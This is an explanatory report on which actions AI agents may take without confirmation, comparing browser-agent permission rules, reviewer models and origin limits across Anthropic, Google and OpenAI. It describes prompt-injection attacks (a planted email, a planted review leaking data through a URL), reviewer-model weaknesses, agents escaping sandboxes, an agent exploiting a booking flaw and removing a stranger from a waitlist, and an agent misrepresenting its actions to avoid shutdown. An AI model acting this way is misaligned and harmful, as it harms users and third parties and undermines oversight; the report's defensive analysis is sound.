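# What AI agents should be allowed to do without confirmation: agent protocols and browser permissions as safety boundaries

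## What changes when an AI system can act?

An AI agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions over many steps. Besides replying to questions as a chatbot does, an agent can search the web, buy a ticket, send a message, edit a file or run a command for its user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers. Other agents work inside a web browser, or across someone's email, calendar and documents.

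Developers have to decide which actions an agent may take on its own, which need confirmation (a person's approval before the action runs), and which are forbidden. An agent that asks for confirmation at every step saves its user little work, but without any confirmation it can spend money or delete files against the user's wishes.

### Harmful answers and harmful actions

A chatbot's bad advice causes harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. An agent can cause harm without any of those steps because it acts directly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for people to use or act on, from agentic AI, which plans and acts without needing a person to step in. Some of an agent's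 actions are easy to undo, such as moving a calendar entry, but an email can't be taken back once a colleague has read it.

A model that refuses to help with something harmful in conversation will often still try to do it when it has tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Most of the tests tried to trick the models into misusing the tools. Over 17,420 runs, all six models sometimes refused in their written reply while also making the forbidden request to a tool. In one case, a model cited data protection protocols in its reply but requested the protected clinical data anyway.

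*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, measures the gap in five smaller open models by sending them matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe action once it had tools. The prompts in the tool condition also named the tools, so wording may account for part of the difference. The model with the 10% rate used tools on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for current commercial agents, but they are good evidence that testing what a model writes cannot replace testing what it does.

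### The agent's loop

A model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness passes it information and can carry out or block the actions it requests. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own". Instead, the model produces a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do one thing, such as send an email, together with the details (recipient, subject and text).

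The harness first sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the model's input, and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI, where a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message.

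Suppose a user types: "find a cheaper hotel for my Lisbon trip, book it, cancel the old one and tell my colleagues". An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a calendar might go about it like this:

1. Read the calendar for the dates of the trip.
2. Search the mailbox for the current hotel booking, its price and its cancellation terms.
3. Search travel sites for rooms on those dates.
4. Open the pages of the likeliest hotels and read their conditions and reviews.
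5. Enter the traveller's name, address and phone number in a booking form.
6. Pay with the saved card.
7. Cancel the old reservation.
8. Look up which colleagues are on the trip.
9. Send them an email with the new address.

In five of the nine steps, the agent only reads information. Step 5 gives personal data to a stranger before any purchase. Steps 6 and 7 can lose the user money permanently if the new rate is non-refundable or the old hotel keeps the deposit, and step 9 can't be undone. The user did, in a sense, ask for all of this, but the request doesn't specify how much cheaper the new booking must be, whether losing a deposit is acceptable, or who counts as a colleague.

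Nobody sees the full list of steps in advance, because the model picks each step after reading the result of the previous one. This separates an agent from a fixed script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip and has a hotel charge rejected for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it pauses and asks whether it may fetch the company's expense policy. Another agent might have fetched the policy without asking, or changed the amount.

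### Why a browser agent starts with so much power

The damage a step can do depends on what the agent can access. When an agent works through separate tools, the user can grant permissions one at a time. For example, the user can always allow it to read the calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

An agent that clicks and types in the user's own browser starts with nearly every power the user has on the sites where they are signed in. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the site can recognise the account. The agent's requests carry the same cookies, so its clicks look like the user's to the bank, the shop and the mail provider. Its powers include access to the mailbox where other sites send password-reset links, but not actions that require a fresh check,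 such as a code from the user's phone or a fingerprint.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) warns that because the agent in its Atlas browser can take many of the actions a user can, the effects of a successful attack could be about as broad, including forwarding private email, sending money or deleting files in the cloud. OpenAI advises people to use a logged-out mode when the task allows it. According to OpenAI's description, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agent in this mode doesn't use the browser's existing cookies or log in to any account without specific approval. Without that approval, it could still compare hotels in Lisbon but couldn't find an old booking in the user's webmail.

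### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

**Overeager action** is a step an agent takes to help with the user's task that goes beyond what the user authorised. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports a case from Australia that became public in August 2026. A man asked his AI assistant for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and it exploited a flaw in the booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

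In an **honest mistake**, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors when an early browser agent ran 100 everyday tasks without its safeguards. The user could have corrected eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The error rate is old and is weak evidence about present agents, but an agent in the hotel task might make the same kind of mistake by canceling a different reservation with a similar name.

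**Prompt injection** is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. An agent can make this mistake because the user's request and the content of web pages reach the model through the same channel, as text, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the model will keep them apart. In an OpenAI demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across a planted email, followed the instructions in it, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. In the hotel task, the attacker's text could be in a guest review at step 4.

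**A misaligned model** pursues a goal of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent that misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down. In March, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it. By August, however, Axios was reporting the gym story alongside a series of far more ominous disclosures.

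It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model is overeager or misaligned. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox (an enforced limit on which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach) to finish a task. This was overeagerness if the model was pursuing the user's goal, but someone who sees only the escape cannot tell whether it was.

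The four causes do not include the user. OpenAI treated harmful user requests as a separate category in its 2025 account, and Anthropic does the same in its account of containment, which covers user carelessness as well as malice. Confirmation offers little protection in these cases because the user who made the harmful request is also the one who confirms it.

### Where a limit can sit

Six places in the system can stop an action, and they differ in what does the stopping.

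| Place | Example from the hotel task | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model has learned to ask before it pays | The model's judgement |
| The harness | A rule holds every payment until the user confirms | Code, unless the harness consults another model |
| The browser or operating system | A sandbox keeps the agent out of the folder with passport scans | Code |
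| The protocol between agent and tools | A label marks the cancellation tool as destructive | Code for the format of messages; the tool maker's honesty for the label |
| The outside service | The hotel's site demands a password before it cancels | Code |
| The person | The user reads the booking summary and says yes | The person's judgement |

An enforced limit holds whatever the model concludes. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program enforces the permission rules, and instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but not what the program allows. In their experiment, Cartagena and Teixeira switched on a layer of fixed rules that blocked forbidden tool calls, and the models kept attempting such calls at the same rate as before. Because the block does not depend on the model's inclinations, it works equally well against an overeager agent, a mistaken one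 and a hijacked one. Liu (2026) argues in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* that institutions should assess a model and its harness together, because many of the risks arise between the model's output and the outside action, where controls on the model alone have little effect.

Permission checks written in code cover only the cases the programmer thought of. The gym's software checked whether a user had the right to book a class or join a queue, but not whether they had the right to remove someone else, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Codex's sandbox also covers less than a user might assume. Bolin explains that it applies to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data, need their own safeguards.

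Fixed rules also don't account for what the user meant. A rule can block or allow all cancellations, but telling the old Lisbon booking from the new one takes judgement about whether the action matches the request. That judgement can come from the agent's model, the user, or a reviewer model, which is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a reviewer model.

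### Misses and false alarms

Any check that rests on judgement can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A useless check can still have a miss rate of zero if it blocks everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero if it allows everything.

Between those extremes, a reviewer has to decide how much suspicion is enough to block an action. Blocking on slight suspicion catches more dangerous actions but also tends to stop more harmless ones, because the two can look alike. For example, the command that cancels the right reservation looks almost the same as the command that cancels the wrong one.

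In Anthropic's March figures for auto mode, a quick first check, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary traffic. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If an agent proposed 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the first check alone would stop about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. With the second check added, about 40 harmless actions would be stopped and one or two dangerous ones missed. The 17% is based on only 52 recorded actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

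The trade-off between misses and false alarms applies to a given check with given information, and more information can ease it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, after outside testers had attacked auto mode, the company gave the reviewer model more context, such as whether the code at stake was public or private, and its miss rate on the testers' attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate alongside that result, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from greater caution.

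## Which actions do today's agents take, ask about or refuse?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish rules for which actions to check when an agent works in a web browser. Anthropic makes Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude model read and click in the user's own browser. Google has built an agent based on its Gemini model into Chrome. OpenAI offers a cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. The cloud browser runs on a remote computer with its own cookies, so it can't use the accounts the user is already signed in to on their own computer. OpenAI also publishes rules for developers who build agents on its models.

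The companies have similar concerns but set different limits on their agents. For example, one of the three agents refuses to pay for a hotel room, while the other two stop and involve the user.

### How much one approval covers

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In automatic mode, it keeps working while a safety check reviews each action and blocks anything that looks unsafe. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. In skip mode, Claude doesn't pause and no automatic check runs. Anthropic recommends skip mode only to people who completely trust every site, file and app involved.

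The newer of the extension's two side panels uses automatic mode by default, so people who start there aren't asked about each step. Anthropic still advises them to watch closely, or switch to manual mode, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

Even in manual mode, Claude doesn't always ask before each action. In the older panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites and the general approach. Claude then works within the plan and asks again only if it needs another website or reaches a sensitive step. The newer panel has no plan, and the user can allow an action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse.

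Someone who allows all actions on their webmail site so that Claude can read their email has also allowed it to archive messages and write replies. The approval remains in place after the task is done. Anthropic makes three exceptions: Claude must still ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information, or grants an authorisation.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent by default asks before it visits any new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. These settings cover only access to sites and don't give the agent permission to make a booking or payment, or to take any other action that is hard to reverse.

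In companies that use OpenAI's Codex, administrators can set separate rules for visiting a site, uploading to it and downloading from it, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. An ordinary approval lasts for either one turn (the agent's work on a single message) or one conversation. Administrators also decide whether employees can save an "always allow" approval, and an employee's approval cannot override an administrator's block. For apps connected to ChatGPT, users can approve the current action along with future low-risk actions on the same account, an option between "once" and "always".

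### Actions that need a person in every mode

Some actions are too serious for a general setting to cover. Anthropic's guide names three that need explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. It also lists actions that Claude must not take even if the user agrees:

- making purchases or other financial transactions, including trades
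- creating accounts
- handling sensitive card or identity data
- deleting things permanently, such as by emptying the trash or deleting emails
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- modifying system files
- giving investment or financial advice
- carrying out instructions found in emails or web pages.

It is unclear what enforces these limits. According to the guide, Claude doesn't pause to ask in skip mode, yet three kinds of action need permission in every mode. Both could be true if skip mode turns off only the routine questions. But if the remaining questions come from Claude's training, they depend on the model's judgement in the only mode that has no automatic check on it.

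Anthropic's guidance on personal data is also inconsistent. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering sensitive information among the actions that Claude confirms with the user, but further down it lists inputting sensitive data among the actions that Claude is prohibited from taking. A user can't tell from this whether Claude will type a passport number into a form after getting permission.

Google is clearer about which of its checks are fixed. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes three triggers for confirmation. The first is a visit to a sensitive site, such as one for banking or personal medical information. Chrome checks the address against a list, so this trigger doesn't depend on the model, but it misses any sensitive site that isn't on the list.

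The second trigger is signing in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. Parker doesn't say whether this check is fixed, but the model can't access the passwords directly, so Chrome can withhold them until the user agrees.

The third trigger covers payments, messages and "other consequential actions", for which the agent "will try to pause". The model has to identify when the next click will have serious effects, which is harder to turn into a fixed rule because a button marked "Continue" might complete a purchase on one site and close a cookie notice on another. In Google's illustration, the agent puts a T-shirt in the cart and then asks the user to take over and pay. Chrome has separate safeguards that limit which sites the agent can use and check whether each action serves the user's goal.

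Google's *Computer use* explains that, for developers who build on Gemini, a safety system can label each proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If an action needs confirmation, the developer's program has to ask the user.

The current rules that OpenAI gives developers, which apply to agents built on its GPT-6 models, have three levels.

| What the agent must do | Examples |
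|---|---|
| Hand control to the user | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser security warning or a paywall |
| Ask immediately before acting, every time | Deleting data; changing sharing settings or access keys; installing new software; sending or posting something for the user; financial transactions; medical care |
| Go ahead if the original request clearly allowed it, and otherwise ask | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; sharing sensitive data for a use the user specified |

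The agent should do all the safe work first and ask just before the risky step. When it asks, it has to explain the action, the risk and how it will use any data. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of the rules written for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had the same three levels with the same entries, so OpenAI did not shorten the list of required confirmations when it released more capable models.

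OpenAI tells developers to enforce the rules in their own software as well as in the model's instructions. If the model requests several clicks at once, the software should stop before the first one that needs confirmation. When the model writes a script, a single approval could cover dozens of actions that the user never sees separately, so OpenAI wants the permission checks inside the functions that the script calls.

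### From built-in rules to written ones

OpenAI's rules began with Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025. OpenAI sorted the user's goals and the agent's individual steps by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. If a user wanted shoes, Operator could search for them and go to the checkout page by itself, but it had to ask before completing the purchase. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and stock trades.

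Operator also had Watch Mode, which paused the agent on certain websites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a stricter version in Operator's successor, released that July. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account, Watch Mode stayed on for the rest of the task. Software can enforce this kind of limit, but it can only check that someone is present, and a person can keep a page open without reading it.

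OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. This is much more convenient than supervising the browser throughout, but the choice of when to pause matters more because there may be nobody watching between pauses.

Until 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow both OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can write for their product. OpenAI can now correct a bad rule by editing text, without retraining the model, and developers can make the agent ask for confirmation more or less often. Ordinary users couldn't write their own policy at launch.

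OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same method for the newer model, which receives a confirmation policy by default. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, adding the policy reduced Astra's rate of unintended outcomes only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%, because the model was already careful without it.

Developers can also instruct an agent to ask less often. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask for clarification, and suggests a prompt to discourage this. The prompt tells the model that it needs no permission for reversible tasks, read-only actions, or anything that the user's instructions "strongly implied". The agent must still get approval as the final step before it publishes a site or writes to an outside application.

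This is looser than OpenAI's rules for agents that operate a browser or desktop, which require "narrow, specific consent" before an agent shares sensitive data. A developer who copies both texts into one agent gives it two standards for the same decision. For example, a user who asks an agent to book a hotel strongly implies that it may give the hotel a phone number, but doesn't say so.

### Do models ask when they should?

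OpenAI tests this by giving a model tasks that call for confirmation and measuring how often it asks. This rate is called recall, so 92% recall means the model failed to ask in 8% of the cases where it should have.

Operator scored 92% for recall in asking for confirmation, on 607 tasks in 20 categories. OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%, but didn't show how it calculated this. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI may have counted every confirmation request as a mistake prevented, which would be correct only if users always noticed the mistake when asked.

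ChatGPT agent scored 91% overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because the test wrongly marked many correct responses as failures. Among the most serious actions, the agent asked for confirmation before 100% of payments and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It refused only 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks it was supposed to refuse, such as transfers between accounts, while a version of Operator had refused 98%.

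OpenAI used an improved test for GPT-5.4, so the scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The model scored 1.00 on payments and high-stakes messages, and 0.94 on general confirmations. GPT-5.2 got the same scores, so moving the policy into written instructions didn't make the model noticeably worse at asking. The remaining failures were in the general category, where the model failed to ask in about one in seventeen cases where it should have. Models seem to recognise payments more easily than less obvious actions that also need confirmation.

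These scores don't measure false alarms. OpenAI does regard needless questions as a fault, and the GPT-5.4 card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviours OpenAI looked for in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But the card doesn't report how often the model asked needlessly in the confirmation test, so we can't tell how many unnecessary interruptions came with the high recall. Parker's account and Anthropic's two guides give neither recall nor the rate of needless questions for their own agents.

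### The criteria behind the lists

Operator's system card states two criteria, the severity of the harm and the ease of reversing it. The three companies' published lists suggest five more specific criteria.

The rules treat similar actions differently because some are easier to undo than others. Anthropic forbids Claude from emptying the trash, but its ban doesn't mention moving a file there. OpenAI lets an agent move or rename files if the original request allowed it, but requires a new confirmation for every deletion.

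The rules about messages and posts exist because of their **effects on other people**, who take them to be the user's own words. The lists cover other ways of affecting people much less. None includes taking away someone else's place in a queue, as the Australian gym member's assistant did, so an agent would have to recognise this as a "consequential" action without a specific rule.

**Money** appears on every list, but none sets an amount, so a bus ticket and a month in a hotel are treated the same. This makes the rule simple to apply, but it also means agents ask many questions about trivial sums.

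**Sensitive data** needs protection because nobody can take it back once it has been shared. OpenAI's definition includes contact details, browsing history and precise location as well as passwords and medical records. OpenAI also counts typing such data into a form as sending it, even before anyone clicks "submit", because a web page can record what a visitor types.

**Changes to the agent's own permissions** are dangerous because they affect later actions. An agent allowed to change its settings might be able to remove the confirmation prompts that would otherwise stop it later. Creating an access key has a similar effect because the key still works after the task ends.

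Meeting any one of these criteria is enough to justify asking the user first. For example, changing who can open a document is free and takes seconds to undo, but it can expose private information in the meantime.

### The hotel task under each set of rules

The table below shows how these rules apply to the nine steps of the Lisbon task. It assumes that Claude in Chrome is in automatic mode and that the user has not given OpenAI's agent any approvals in advance.

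| Step | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 8: read the calendar and mailbox | Goes ahead if the automatic check allows it | Goes ahead, but asks before using a saved password | The user signs in, then the agent goes ahead |
| 3 and 4: search and read travel sites | Goes ahead if the automatic check allows it | Goes ahead unless a site is on the sensitive list | The cloud browser asks before each new site |
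| 5: enter name, address and phone number | Asks, if Claude treats these as sensitive | No specific rule; a model judges | Asks |
| 6: pay with the saved card | Refuses | Tries to ask, or has the user pay | Asks |
| 7: cancel the old reservation | No specific rule; the automatic check decides | No specific rule; a model judges | Asks |
| 9: email the colleagues | No specific rule; the automatic check decides | Tries to ask | Asks |

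The companies disagree most about payment. Claude in Chrome can find a hotel room but can't pay for it. Google's agent tries to involve the user in the payment, and OpenAI's agent can complete the purchase once the user approves it. Barring Claude from paying protects the user from a wrong purchase, but the user could end up without a room if Claude cancelled the old reservation before the new one was paid for.

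Claude in Chrome is the strictest of the three about money, but it is the only one whose published rules would let it email the colleagues without trying to ask first. Anthropic advises users to watch closely when Claude sends messages, which puts the responsibility on them. OpenAI's rules require confirmation for every message, even when the user has already asked the agent to tell the colleagues. This gives the user a chance to check the recipients the agent has chosen.

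An agent following OpenAI's approach asks the most questions. It asks once for each new travel site and then up to four more times, about the personal details, the payment, the cancellation and the email. OpenAI's rules let an agent combine several risky actions in one question if they are well defined and about to happen, so it could show the new price and the old hotel's cancellation terms together and ask once about both.

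The companies also disagree about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Anthropic forbids Claude to bypass them, while OpenAI's developer rules let an agent solve them after the user agrees.

### Where the criteria are hard to apply

An agent can leak private data just by opening a web page, which seems to be the safest thing it can do. A web address can contain data, usually after a question mark, and the browser sends the address to the website to fetch the page. Suppose a planted hotel review tells the agent to check availability at an address on the attacker's website that ends with the traveller's name and booking number. The attacker receives both when the agent opens the page, even if the agent never fills in a form or clicks a button.

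OpenAI's rules count a visit to such an address as sending the data, so the agent has to ask. Parker describes a fixed check in Chrome that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. This is stronger protection against the planted review because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. Claude's automatic mode checks actions for attempts to send data out, but skip mode doesn't. OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6 lets an agent take "read-only actions" without permission, so the agent might open the address unless the developer has also included the data rules.

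A draft can cause a similar problem. Writing one is normally harmless because nobody else sees it until the user sends it. But if the agent drafts its message to the colleagues in a shared trip document, the document may save every change automatically, and anyone who has it open can read the draft as the agent writes it. Deleting the text later doesn't undo that. Because the agent never clicks "send", a check that looks for outgoing messages could miss the disclosure.

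OpenAI counts any step that shares the user's data with a third party as sending, so its rules would cover a draft that contained a phone number. They are less clear about a draft that contains only a blunt remark about the old hotel or a colleague's taste. OpenAI's advice to finish the work before asking increases the risk here, since the agent would write the whole draft in public before requesting approval. It would be safer for the agent to check who can see the document, write somewhere private and ask before copying the text into the document.

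The third difficulty is that the consequences of an action can change with time. Suppose cancelling the old reservation is free until midnight and costs the deposit after that. Even if the agent cancels before midnight, the user might not get the same room back at the same price. None of the published lists makes a rule depend on a deadline.

If ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches the cancellation at 11:30 at night and waits for confirmation while the user is asleep, the free cancellation period runs out. OpenAI's instruction to ask immediately before the risky action makes this more likely, because it puts the question as late as possible. Cancelling without an answer isn't clearly better, since the user may not want to give up the old room at the new hotel's price. An agent that has read the cancellation terms, including the deadline, at step 2 could raise the question then, while the user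 is probably still awake, and ask what to do if it gets no reply.

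## Which websites may a browser agent read and act on?

A limit on which websites an agent may open takes effect earlier than a confirmation rule, which applies when the agent reaches a risky step. An agent that can't open the user's bank website can't move money there, whatever it has read on other sites. Browsers have kept websites apart since the 1990s, but their rules restrict the programs inside web pages and leave users free to carry information from one site to another. A browser agent carries information between sites the way a user does, so these rules mostly don't restrict it.

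### How browsers keep websites apart

Suppose someone has their bank's website open in one tab and a hostile page in another. Both pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. Without restrictions, a script on the hostile page could read the account balance in the other tab or fill in the bank's transfer form.

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington, prevents this. The browser gives every page an origin, made up of the scheme, host and port in its address. A script on one page can read another page only if both have the same origin. Even the http and https versions of a page have different origins.

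The policy also applies inside a single page. Many pages contain frames, areas that show a page from another website, such as an advertisement or a map. The outer page and the frame can't read each other's content unless they explicitly allow it.

Site isolation protects the bank if the hostile page exploits a bug in the browser. Chrome runs pages from different sites in separate processes, and the operating system keeps their memory separate. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* explains that this lets the main browser process restrict which origins each page's process may read or control. If a hostile page took over its own process, the bank's page would still be in a different one.

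None of this restricts the user, who can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into any web form. The browser treats that as the user's own decision.

### How an agent carries data across

An agent can read a bank's page, keep the text in its context, then open another site and type there. If text on the second site tricks the agent into repeating what it read at the bank, that site receives the bank data. The same-origin policy doesn't stop this, because no script on the second site accessed the bank's page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that in a browser with such an agent, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

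An agent can also leak data between sites without an attacker. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built test pages that each contained a frame from another site, such as an email account. They gave the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, ordinary tasks such as writing a summary of the whole page in a text box on that page. In every run, the agent copied private data from the frame into the outer page. Nobody had asked it to move data between sites, but the frame was part of what it saw. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted instructions, the researchers saw no such leak. Frames therefore deserve particular attention, since a user may not realise that part of a page comes from another site.

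### Chrome's origin sets

Google's design for Chrome extends the idea of separate origins to the agent. Parker calls the mechanism Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two lists:

- **Read-only origins**, whose content the agent may see.
- **Read-writable origins**, where it may also click and type.

In the Lisbon task, a hotel review site could be read-only, while the booking site would have to be read-writable. A planted review could still mislead the agent, but the agent couldn't post the traveller's details to the review site. It could send anything it learned only to sites on the read-writable list.

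The agent's main model, which Parker calls the planner, reads the pages and proposes where to go next. When it proposes an origin that isn't yet on the lists, a gating function judges whether the site is relevant to the user's task. Chrome adds the origin and loads the page only if the function approves it. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself. If the user has shared an open tab with the agent, the planner can use the tab's content, but it still can't add an origin without the gating function's approval.

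The gating function never sees the content of web pages, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly with planted text. But it depends on a proposal from the planner, which has read that text. A hostile site whose name suggests cheap rooms in Lisbon might well look relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

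After a page loads, Chrome is supposed to remove any frame whose origin isn't on the lists before the planner sees the page. The advertisement beside the hotel's prices is then visible only to the user. This removes a place where attackers could plant instructions and a source of accidental leaks like those in BrowserOS.

The origin lists don't stop the model from attaching private data to an address on a permitted site. Chrome's fixed check on the addresses the model writes covers this gap.

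### The User Alignment Critic

Because limits on origins don't control what the agent does on a site it can reach, Chrome also has the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini that reviews each action after the planner proposes it and before the browser carries it out. The Critic receives a description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered content. It approves the action if it serves the user's stated goal and rejects it otherwise. After a rejection, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try another route or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

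The Critic doesn't read the page, so an instruction in a hotel review to approve a transfer can't reach it directly. It can reject a visit to the bank's payment form during a hotel search because the action doesn't fit the task. But the Critic also has less information than the planner. "Cancel a reservation on the hotel's site" fits the Lisbon request whether the agent has selected the right reservation or someone else's, and the difference may be visible only on the page. An attacker who can steer the planner can also influence the Critic indirectly, by making the planner propose a harmful action that sounds like part of the task.

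The design makes some attacks harder for clear reasons. But Parker gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for either the Critic or the gating function, so people outside Google can't tell from the account how often the two models are wrong.

### How much of the design has Google shipped?

Parker's December 2025 description was partly a plan, because the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Chrome therefore had a list of places where the agent could act but no separate limit on what it could read, which it needs in order to remove unrelated frames. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, in which Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins.

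Google has since released the agent to many more people under the name auto browse. It reached some users outside companies with Chrome 144, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that by October 2026 paying subscribers in India could use it on desktop and Android.

The most recent account of the protections is *Future Mode Part 2*, from August. In it, Berschadski (2026) describes the User Alignment Critic as part of auto browse and says that Google is limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task. Berschadski doesn't mention the read-only set or the hiding of frames, so this account doesn't show whether Google has shipped them.

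In the public source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, the agent's settings file turns on a general check on moves between origins, which includes asking the user before the agent opens sensitive sites. A stricter setting, which would confirm each new origin with Google's server or with the user, is off by default. So is a screenshot method that can black out frames from other sites. Google can change such settings for groups of users without changing the code, so these defaults don't settle whether the full design is running, but they give no reason to think that it is running everywhere. For now, a cautious user should assume that auto browse can read whatever a page contains, including its frames.

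### What seven browsers let their agents reach

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, presented the broadest comparison of these products in April 2026. In late January and early February, they tested the latest stable Mac versions of seven browsers with built-in or added agents. They tested ChatGPT Atlas twice because its agent mode can do things that its ordinary chat panel can't.

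The researchers made a web page stating that Alice likes cats and added a frame from another origin stating that Alice likes horses. Then they asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the frame. They used similar pages to test whether agents could read other tabs, hidden text and passwords, and whether agents would type into a form. They counted one success as a yes. When an agent failed or refused, they tried at least three times in fresh chats.

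| Browser and agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Only through chat memory | Only after switching to agent mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
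| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Reading across origins is most dangerous when the agent can also write. Copilot could read any open tab but couldn't type into a page, so a hijacked Copilot would have had trouble sending data out by typing. The four agents that read frames from other origins could also type, so a hostile page that hijacked one could use it to collect data from one site and enter it on another.

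The study recorded what agents did, which is weaker evidence of their limits than a record of what they were able to do. Firefox's limit was clearly built into the program. When the user clicked "Summarize page", the browser sent the agent text that left out the frames, and the agent received nothing else. In other cases the model may have declined. Atlas' ordinary chat panel had sometimes included frame content in earlier trials, which suggests that its later refusals came from the model. A different request might get past such a limit.

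Claude in Chrome also read a password that the page showed only as dots, as did Atlas in agent mode when logged in. It was the only agent that ran its own scripts inside pages, including inside frames from other origins. Anthropic supplies it as an extension with access to every site, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner single it out for particular caution in their advice to users.

### The theft on ChatGPT Atlas

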